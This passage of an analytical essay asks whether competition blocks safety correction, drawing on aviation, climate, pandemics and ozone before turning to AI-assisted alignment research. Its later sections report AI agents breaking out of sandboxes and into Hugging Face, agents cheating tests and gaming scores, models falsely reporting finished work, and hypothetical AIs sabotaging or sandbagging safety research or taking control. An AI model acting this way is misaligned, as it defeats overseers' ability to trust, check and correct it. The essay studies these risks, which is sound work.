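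The political pressure is better documented, but mainly in diaries and memoirs, and historians can't say exactly who insisted on the date. The cause of the jam is also uncertain. The official inquiry blamed air pressure squeezing the container, while the rocket engineer Boris Chertok suspected that a shortcut in the factory had left its walls sticky.

The failed tests show that planners accepted known dangers, but they are weaker evidence that a rival's speed left them no choice. A fire had killed three American astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, and the Americans didn't fly another crew until October 1968. The Soviet Union launched Komarov during that pause. Its leaders may have seen a chance to get ahead, so a pause by one competitor doesn't necessarily make the other more careful.

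### How competing airlines became safer

Commercial aviation is a strong counterexample to the idea that competition prevents people from correcting mistakes. In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the risk of dying in an accident or attack on a commercial flight:

| Period | Passenger boardings worldwide for each death |
| --- | --- |
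| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, even though the United States removed most controls on airline fares and routes in 1978 and other countries later did the same. The safest period in the table includes both 737 MAX crashes.

Flying became safer partly because of better engines, instruments and simulators. But aviation also has institutions that help with each part of the correction cycle. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while the FAA makes the rules. The board can therefore criticize the FAA's decisions without having to defend its own. Courts can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute them.

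Airlines also share information about near-accidents. In 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching an airport near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. Two years later the government set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots wouldn't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

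Finally, regulators can ground a whole fleet, as they did with another Boeing aircraft, the 787, in January 2013 after two battery incidents that killed nobody. Grounding makes every airline that uses the aircraft wait, so none can gain by continuing to fly it. This removes one of the rewards for carelessness, as does requiring every pharmaceutical company to run drug trials.

These institutions still depend on what companies tell them. The FAA let Boeing employees do part of its certification work, and at least four of them knew about the test pilot's slow reaction but didn't report it to the agency. The investigation of the 787's batteries had already found inadequate FAA oversight and flawed safety assumptions, but similar failures still occurred with the MAX.

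### Why disasters can't show how often competition causes them

Anyone who studies only disasters will tend to find schedule pressure, because most large projects have schedules. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 dangerous projects are rushed and 200 aren't, and that 1% of each group ends in disaster. Eight of the ten disasters will involve rushing, even though rushing made no difference. If rushing instead quadruples the chance of disaster, from 0.5% to 2%, 16 of the 17 disasters will involve it. Three disasters picked at random would all involve rushing about half the time in the first case and about four-fifths of the time in the second, so they would be only weak evidence of which case was true. Famous disasters are even weaker evidence, because people usually pick them for already illustrating a point.

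Ignored warnings have the same problem. Engineers probably raised concerns about many aircraft that went on to fly safely, but nobody publishes a long inquiry into those. Investigators also know which warning turned out to be right, whereas managers at the time may have had dozens of warnings and no way to know which one was right.

To estimate the effect of competition, researchers need to include projects that didn't fail. The economist Nancy Rose took a similar approach in 1990, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, especially at smaller airlines. This suggests that financial pressure can make flying more dangerous, even in an industry that is getting safer overall. The study doesn't isolate the effect of competition, though, because airlines can lose money for other reasons.

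The disasters are more useful for explaining how a correction can fail. The emails and test records show that some people at Boeing and NASA noticed the faults in time, so ignorance alone can't explain why the faults weren't corrected.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers can accept known faults in much the same way. Two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool warned the company about them, but staff let the test continue. Staff could also start to treat frequent failures as normal if they are usually harmless, for example if several generations of models keep reaching outside their sandboxes in tests without hurting anyone.

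Boeing's description of MCAS shows why regulators would need enough access to judge changes for themselves under AI rules that depend on the size of a change, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period. The new state laws on reporting AI incidents don't create an independent investigator or give anyone the power to suspend a model's use.

Some differences between AI and these cases make AI harder to correct. A plane crash is obvious and kills a limited number of people, so others can study the wreckage. A misaligned AI might do harm for months before anyone noticed, or do so much that nobody could recover. An AI system might also try to pass its tests, which an aircraft can't do. Damage to the shuttle's O-rings was no harder to detect in 1986 than in 1981, so engineers could learn more by inspecting them again.

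Aviation also had a long time to learn. In Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the risk halved about every nine years on average. At that rate, it would fall by only about a third during a five-year takeoff. AI developers can retrain and test a model much faster than Boeing can redesign an aircraft. But airlines learned many lessons from fatal crashes, and people couldn't learn that way from an AI that had permanently taken control.

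## Whether societies use long warnings: climate change and pandemics

Boeing and NASA had months or years to act on their warnings, but societies have sometimes had decades. If people usually deal with slow dangers before they become severe, gradual AI progress should leave time for enough corrections, even with some racing. Climate change and pandemics are evidence against the premise that people usually deal with slow dangers in time, though the responses to ozone depletion and the year-2000 computer bug support it.

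### Climate change since 1896

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the planet would warm if the air contained more carbon dioxide. In 1965 science advisers told President Lyndon Johnson that burning fossil fuels could change the climate. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated for the US National Academy of Sciences that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. In the foreword to the panel's report, Verner Suomi warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

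In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Emissions from fossil fuels instead rose by about a third over that period.

Governments signed a general climate convention in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country makes a pledge, but each chooses its own and faces no penalty for missing it.

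Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) describes the latest yearly assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which found that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable, though governments agreed in Paris to try to keep to that limit. The most ambitious path back to 1.5°C would require a 45% cut in emissions by 2035, but countries have pledged cuts of 11–15%.

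The first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47°C warmer than the pre-industrial average, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that UNEP projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies.

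But people have done something about climate change. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected 3–3.5°C of warming. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016. UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), credits climate policies with some real reductions and notes that solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts.

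Clean energy has also become much cheaper. The cost of building large solar plants fell 88% between 2010 and 2025, or about 13% a year (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*). Large batteries, which store solar power for the evening, cost around 95% less than in 2010, and their cost fell by almost 30% in 2025 alone (Creamer, 2026, *Co-location of utility-scale solar with batteries emerging as ‘default configuration’*). Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere created a market for solar panels, and Chinese manufacturers competing to supply it drove prices down. Competition can therefore speed up the correction of a mistake when companies make their money by selling the safer product.

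Cheaper clean energy hasn't yet solved climate change. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels this year, partly because the war in Iran disrupted oil supplies. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand, and fossil fuels still meet some of the rest. Including deforestation and other land-use changes, total carbon dioxide emissions will rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

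### Carlsmith's comparison with AI

Carlsmith uses this history to argue that warnings about AI might not be enough. A scientific consensus on climate change began to form in the 1980s, but more than 30 years later the problem was still getting worse. He says this happened because many people and organizations were involved, some of them denied the evidence, and those who could do the most harm had little reason to stop.

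He also grants that harm from AI could be more immediate and direct than harm from climate change, and that it could be easier to tell who caused it. An oil executive suffers little from climate change, and not for decades, whereas an AI executive might die in a catastrophe their own company caused. That should make AI developers more careful than oil companies.

However, each decision to release a system may add so little danger that it seems worth the risk. If 100 releases each carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. The most confident developers would probably make more than their share of those releases.

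The differences he grants apply best to visible failures. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm was quick and investigators could trace it to one company. A system that hid its aims would cause no visible harm for years, and then might cause more than anyone could repair.

Climate change is also more forgiving because a partial correction still helps. UNEP says every additional fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible damage, for example to ice sheets, so keeping warming to 2.6°C instead of 3.5°C is worth a great deal even though both miss the target. A partial correction might be worth much less at a first critical try with AI, if the problems people left unfixed were enough to let AI take control.

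### Warnings before Covid-19

SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. Governments responded by agreeing in 2005 to stronger international rules on reporting outbreaks. After the influenza pandemic of 2009, a committee reviewing those rules concluded that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency that August, about five months after laboratories identified the virus.

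In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up after Ebola, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It described a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend money during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. The first Global Health Security Index, published that October, scored 195 countries on their preparedness, and the average was 40.2 out of 100. The United States scored highest, at 83.5, and later had more than a million deaths from Covid-19.

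Najmul Haider and colleagues reported in *Epidemiology & Infection* in 2020 that countries' preparedness scores did not correlate with how quickly they detected Covid-19 or how many people died of it. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and also found that these scores explained little of the difference in outcomes. Infections were lower where people trusted the government and each other.

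But rich countries have older populations and count deaths more completely, which makes well-prepared countries look worse. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 and found fewer excess deaths in countries with higher preparedness scores. Some of these researchers had worked on the index, but the adjustments were reasonable. The scores probably measured useful capacities that governments didn't always use. The same could be true of AI companies' safety frameworks.

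Countries that had suffered an earlier outbreak often did better against Covid-19. MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. The government then changed its laws so that it could approve tests quickly in an emergency, and in 2020 it approved one about two weeks after finding its first case of Covid-19. By the end of 2021 South Korea had reported less than a tenth as many deaths per person as the United States. A small disaster can therefore lead a country to correct its mistakes, but South Korea's experience didn't persuade most other governments to make the same changes. Preparing for one danger also doesn't always help with the next. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans were mostly about influenza.

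### Fast vaccines and a slow treaty

Scientists used the warnings better than governments did. After SARS and MERS, some worked out how to stabilize the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and others spent years developing vaccines based on messenger RNA. When Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the new virus in January 2020, vaccine designers could start within days. Britain authorized the first of these vaccines on December 2, less than 11 months later. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines had prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year, or nearly 20 million counting unreported deaths.

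Governments helped by paying for factories before the trials had finished, so companies could do several steps at once. The companies competed to finish first, but regulators still made all of them run large trials.

Agreement between governments has taken much longer. According to WHO, its members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. But countries can't start joining it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria, along with the vaccines and treatments that companies make from them. Poorer countries fear they will hand over samples and then be unable to get the vaccines. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 for that reason.

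The negotiators missed their first target, May 2026. A seventh round of talks also ended without a breakthrough (BSS, *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September*, 2026). In September they were still discussing which diseases the annex should cover and what countries should do when they found one (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Some delegations saw no reason to rush. In November a Brazilian negotiator reported considerable progress (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

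If they meet it, the negotiations will have taken almost five and a half years, longer than the whole takeoff in the earlier five-year example. The negotiations followed a pandemic that had killed millions of people, a far more severe event than a warning shot.

### The ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but companies found other uses for the chemicals and the industry resisted further limits. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation began to seem unlikely.

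In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont resumed its research and in 1986 announced its support for international limits. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had fully established what caused the hole.

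Governments could act without being sure because they had built in ways to change the rules. They tightened the rules in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and 1999, about once every two and a half years. A five-year takeoff would leave time for two such revisions, but for only one renewal of pledges under the Paris Agreement, which countries make every five years.

The protocol also helped people correct violations. Emissions of one banned CFC began to rise after 2012. Scientists noticed this in atmospheric measurements, published their findings in 2018, and traced much of the increase to eastern China the next year. Emissions then fell sharply. People took several years to notice the problem, even with good measurements of the whole atmosphere, but only one or two to fix it. Scientists now expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

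### The year-2000 fault

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known this since at least the 1970s, but few organizations did much about it until the 1990s. Organizations worldwide then spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on the problem, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

The economist John Quiggin has argued that much of this spending was unnecessary, because countries and organizations that did little also had few problems. Their experience is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but those that started late could use repairs that others had already developed, and many depended less on computers. The case shows that people can complete an enormous number of repairs by a deadline, though not that all the repairs were needed.

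Competition mostly helped. A bank that couldn't keep track of its customers' accounts would have lost business, and its rivals had nothing to gain by leaving the fault in their own systems. However, companies worried that they could be sued for sharing information about the fault, or accused of conspiring. So in 1998 the US Congress limited their liability and temporarily exempted them from competition law to let them work on repairs together.

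### Five conditions

The two successes had several advantages over the two failures:

| Danger | Cost of acting | Who has to act | Substitutes | Clarity of blame | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone depletion | Low; CFCs were about 2% of DuPont's sales | A few large producers and their governments | Within a few years, once companies expected regulation | High: one family of chemicals | None, but the hole was alarming |
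| Year-2000 fault | High in total, affordable for most organizations | Every owner of a faulty program | Corrected programs | High: each owner's own system | Exact |
| Climate change | Very high at first, now falling | Nearly every country, company and household | Poor for decades, now good for electricity | Low: everyone contributes | None; damage builds up gradually |
| Pandemics | Low compared with the damage | Nearly every government | None in advance for an unknown disease, though earlier research helps | Often disputed | None; the next one could come at any time |
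| Misaligned AI | Low for some monitoring, high for slower progress | A few companies and states, but more over time | Partial for today's faults, unknown for much stronger systems | High for visible failures, low for hidden ones | Unknown |

Four cases can't show which of five conditions matters most, particularly since the successes differ from the failures in several ways. But they rule out some simple explanations. Low cost isn't enough, because governments neglected pandemics even though preparing was cheap. A small number of actors isn't necessary, because a great many organizations repaired their own computers. A deadline isn't necessary either, since the ozone treaty had none.

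Government policy, as well as luck, affects whether substitutes are found. DuPont looked for them when it expected regulation and stopped when it didn't, and solar panels became cheap after governments paid people to install them. AI developers might likewise find cheaper ways to make systems safe if they expected a rule requiring it.

### How much of the delay came from competition

Climate change and pandemics show that people can waste decades of warning, but they support the claim about AI racing only if competition caused the waste. An example with invented numbers shows how to distinguish competition from free riding, in which a country leaves others to pay for something that benefits everyone.

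Suppose a country could cut its emissions at a cost of 10, and the cut would be worth 3 to the country and 30 to the rest of the world. If the country acted alone, it would also lose 5 in business to foreign companies. It wouldn't make the cut even without foreign competition, because 10 is more than 3, so the problem is free riding. If the cut were instead worth 12 to the country, competition would be to blame, because the country would make the cut at a cost of 10 but not at a total cost of 15.

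Gan's model similarly divides AI labs' incentives into the harm they ignore because it falls on others and the prize for arriving first. A common rule can deal with both, but protecting careful countries from foreign competition, for example with a carbon tax on imports, would deal only with the second.

Free riding probably explains much of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared American estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits to the United States. Cutting CFCs would have cost the country $21 billion and brought it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. The Kyoto Protocol would have cost it $325 billion for a benefit of $12 billion. Economists now usually estimate much greater damage from climate change, but politicians in the 1990s had estimates like these.

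Competition also played a part. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set limits for rich countries but not developing ones. The fear of losing business to other countries may have been exaggerated, though. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules had only small effects on trade and on where companies located their factories, compared with things like transport costs and the availability of workers.

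Disbelief was another cause, and some companies encouraged it. In Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report*, Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, blames "climate deception and obstruction by fossil fuel interests", along with weak action by richer countries. A monopoly oil company would have had just as much reason to mislead people, because it would also have wanted to protect its product from regulation.

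One country's politics can also undo some of what others achieve. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* found that projected warming under countries' pledges had fallen by about 0.3°C in a year. However, 0.1°C of this came from a change in method, and the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. That withdrawal had more to do with domestic politics and disbelief in climate change than with competitive pressure.

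Short political horizons are the most likely reason governments neglect pandemics. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparation, even though, by the researchers' estimate, a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. Voters would give a president the same incentives if the country had no foreign rivals. Competition between countries matters more once an outbreak begins. A government that reports a new disease may lose trade and tourists, so it has a reason to keep quiet, as a company does when its AI fails.

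Competition seems to explain a moderate part of the delay on climate change and a small part of the failure to prepare for pandemics. These cases are good evidence against assuming that people will use a long warning, but weak evidence that competition stops them. They also suggest that AI developers could waste a lot of time even if the race between them ended, because some would doubt the danger and politicians would still have elections to win.

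The ozone treaty gives clearer evidence about competition. American CFC producers had faced stricter rules than most of their European rivals since 1978, and they expected more. Competition had been a reason for them to resist rules at home, but it now led them to support an international limit that would bind their rivals too. The treaty also restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't refuse to join and still sell freely to members.

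### Where AI falls

Warnings about AI are also fairly old. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want, since they might be unable to interfere once it had started. For decades nobody could do much to act on this warning, because no machine was capable enough to test.

AI is closer to CFCs than to carbon dioxide in the number of actors involved. Five of the leading American developers signed the White House Accord, and a rule covering them and a few Chinese companies would apply to most of the strongest systems. This small group may not keep its lead, because other developers catch up. Monitoring like OpenAI's is also affordable, so a common rule about monitoring or reporting has a reasonable chance of success.

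Slowing AI development looks more like the climate problem. It would threaten trillions of dollars of planned investment, nobody can offer customers a safe substitute for an AI system stronger than any that exists, and people disagree about how close the danger is. Like DuPont, the companies that asked for a slowdown in September 2026 wanted a limit that would also bind their rivals, but the government gave them an accord without such a limit. If competition law really is an obstacle, the year-2000 law would be a useful precedent, because it allowed companies to cooperate on a specific problem for a limited time.

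Even a success like the ozone treaty might be slow for AI. Governments signed it 28 months after scientists reported the hole, and it came into force almost 44 months after the report. If an equally alarming AI failure happened on the first day of a five-year takeoff, a treaty that took as long would be in force for only about the last 16 months. Negotiators in the 1980s also had a head start, because scientists had been studying CFCs for 11 years and governments had already agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer. An AI treaty would probably have to start from a draft governments had written before the failure.

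## Using AI to do alignment research under race pressure

AI might speed up alignment research more than it could speed up a treaty, which can't go much faster than the people negotiating it. In AI-assisted alignment, AI systems do the research on making later AI systems safe. Thousands of copies of an AI researcher could work in parallel, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says this could in principle compress months of human research into hours. If people could complete a 12-month correction cycle in a few days, even a takeoff lasting a month would leave time for several corrections, and losing some of them to competition might not matter much. This approach wouldn't require developers to slow down or governments to reach an agreement.

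### Leike's proposal and Carlsmith's defence of it

In 2022 Leike proposed that people build an AI system just aligned enough to help align more capable ones, instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He called this a minimal viable product, the business term for the simplest version of a product good enough to use. He thought it was often easier to recognize a good idea than to have one, so researchers could ask a model for a million ideas and look for the best. But he conceded that a similar system might speed up capability research even more than alignment research, since the two kinds of research involve much the same daily work.

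OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company hoped to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

In April 2025 Carlsmith defended the approach in more detail. He argued that an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would itself be such an AI. So if people can solve alignment without AI, they can also build an AI that helps them solve it faster. They might be able to build that AI even if they couldn't solve alignment on their own.

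Carlsmith also thinks people may have little choice but to use AI for alignment research. In a March 2025 essay, he describes two feedback loops, one in which AI improves AI capabilities and another in which it improves safety. If the first speeds up while safety research still depends on a small number of humans, he expects disaster unless alignment is fairly easy or developers hold back a great deal.

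### What became of OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never got close to that, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. In April 2026, Tech Brew cited a New Yorker report that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

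The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. Even the most generous version would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's computing power. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, for example, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 8% of the total a year later and about 3% a year after that.

Leike resigned that month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Competition for customers may explain part of this, but office politics mattered too. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and after that the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had begun earlier.

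Competition also gave the researchers another place to work. In August, Fortune (2024) listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI. He and Leike both co-wrote Anthropic's April 2026 study, so a rival took over some of the work that OpenAI had neglected.

### Agents on problems with a score

Wen and colleagues asked their agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People may face a similar problem when they supervise AIs cleverer than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers.

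Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day over seven days would have worked 112. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

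A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and following instructions hidden in a document. They set five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each fault:

1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it.
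2. A separate AI monitor checks that the code matches the paper and doesn't use test data or answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
4. A separate program scores the result and rejects it if the model has become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
5. The agents share what they learned and try again, for up to 48 hours.

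The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults.

| | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Up to 48 hours per fault | Up to 8 hours per idea |
| Chances to test and revise | Roughly 150 methods per fault | None |
| Hourly cost | About $4 per agent, plus chips for training | $150 |
| Maximum labour cost | $960 per fault | $1,200 per idea |

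The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. These methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On average, the agents' methods overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to be an overestimate. Anthropic's summary compares the agents' 85% on deception with an average of 20% for the human proposals, but Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

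The experiment most relevant to a takeoff used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both figures cover only the ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

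Anthropic sells the models that did this research, so it has an interest in the results, although it has published code for both studies. The studies still suggest much larger gains than its staff reported a few months earlier. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) mentions an informal poll from around November 2025 in which Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If the smaller teams could do as much with the tools as the full teams could without them, the tools made each person about 11% to 33% more productive.

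### One fast step in a slow cycle

The agents in these studies were fixing faults that people had already noticed and learned to measure, so they sped up only one step of the correction cycle. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that multiplying research output by 100 would require automating 99% of the tasks, and multiplying it by 1,000 would require 99.9%. If people still have to do 1% of the work, the job takes at least a hundredth as long as before, however fast the AI is.

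In the earlier illustration of a five-year takeoff, people worked on one fault at a time, and rivalry added four months to each 12-month cycle. If each of the four steps takes three months without rivalry, AI would change the number of corrections as follows:

| Steps that AI shortens to two days each | Without rivalry | With rivalry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 3 |
| Fixing | 6 | 4 |
| Noticing, explaining and fixing | 18 | 8 |

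AI help makes everyone better off here, even with rivalry. But the same four-month delay eliminates two corrections in the first row and ten in the last. Once research is fast, persuading competitors to adopt the results takes up most of the cycle. AI could shorten that step too, for example by finding fixes that are easier to adopt.

### More labour for both sides

So far the length of the takeoff has stayed the same, but developers can also use AI researchers to shorten it. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when extra AI labour favours safety. Let *L* be the amount of AI labour, *s* the share that works on safety and *c* the share that works on capability. Together the shares add up to 1. Then

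safety progress = (*sL*)^*b*

capability progress = (*cL*)^*a*

The exponents show how much each kind of research gains from extra labour. At 0.5, a hundred times as much labour makes research ten times as fast. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

safety progress / capability progress = (*s*^*b* / *c*^*a*) × *L*^(*b* − *a*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, *L* drops out. More AI labour then speeds up both kinds of research equally, and how much safety work developers do for each advance in capability depends only on how they divide that labour.

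Suppose a developer puts 10% of its AI labour into safety and makes four corrections for every new generation of its models. Its AI labour then grows a hundredfold. If corrections per generation rise and fall with the ratio above, the developer makes this many:

| Research that gains more from AI labour | Safety share stays at 10% | Share falls to 5% | Share falls to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
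| Neither (*a* = *b* = 0.5) | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Safety (*b* = 0.6, *a* = 0.4) | 10 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Capability (*b* = 0.4, *a* = 0.6) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If AI speeds up capability and safety research equally and the safety share stays at 10%, a generation that used to take 12 months takes about five weeks. The developer still makes only four corrections before the next, more dangerous generation arrives, even though it now makes more than three a month instead of one every three months. If AI speeds up capability research more, the developer would have to raise its safety share from 10% to about 46% to keep making four corrections per generation.

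But if a common rule keeps each generation at 12 months, safety research that is ten times as fast produces 40 corrections per generation instead of four. Using AI to do safety research is therefore a poor reason to abandon limits on speed, because it makes each month of delay more valuable.

Nobody knows the values of *a* and *b*. Capability research might gain more because its results are easier to measure, or safety research might because it has been so short of people. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, whereas capability research may be limited more by chips than by people. The model also treats the two kinds of research as separate, although better ways of checking an AI's work would help with both.

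### Results that are hard to check

Carlsmith thinks how well alignment research can be automated depends a lot on how people can check it. Sometimes they can look at a number, as Chen and colleagues did. Sometimes they need to interpret experiments and test predictions, as in physics or biology. Sometimes they can only think and argue about it, as in philosophy. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds. He worries more about the third, which includes deciding whether all the evidence adds up to a good argument that a system is safe.

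He finds some comfort in companies having the same problem in other fields. They can't sell an AI scientist if customers can't tell whether its work is any good, so they have a strong commercial reason to develop better checks. However, he says these checks might come too late in the takeoff, and that alignment research may be unusually hard to check. He hopes that people can first automate the experiments and then use those experiments to find better ways of checking the arguments.

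Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next one is safe. Even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work, people could end up confident that a dangerous system is safe.

One reason is that, as Wentworth described, training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people overlook. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being examined that it is in a test. Copies of the same model may also share a mistake, so a thousand experiments could look like overwhelming evidence but all rest on one wrong assumption.

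People might discover such a mistake only after they have released a dangerous system. If each generation's safety judgement had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten judgements over ten generations would be right is about 60%.

Bowkis and colleagues cite signs that AI gets less honest about its work as the work gets harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. People can catch this fairly easily now because they know the tasks are impossible, but they won't know whether an open research problem can be solved.

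Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on tasks without a clear measure of success, despite working on them for much of the year. But he says decisions that require good research judgement take up only a small part of alignment researchers' time, so automating the rest would still help a lot. Researchers could also have models repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would catch results that were due to luck, but it might miss a mistake that every copy of a model makes.

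### Helpers that cheat

An AI with hidden aims could sabotage safety research, or do it badly on purpose while working hard on capability. Carlsmith suggests three ways to get useful work anyway. The first AIs able to do this research may not have such aims, particularly if people give them limited, short-term tasks. If some do, people may be able to detect and remove those aims. As a last resort, people could use AIs they don't trust for work they can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and thinks people should stop relying on it as soon as they can.

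A developer in a hurry might rely on AI alignment researchers for longer and check their work less thoroughly. Agents already cheat in ways their supervisors don't expect. In Wen and colleagues' study, some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching whether their score rose. None of the researchers had predicted this or the agents' other tricks.

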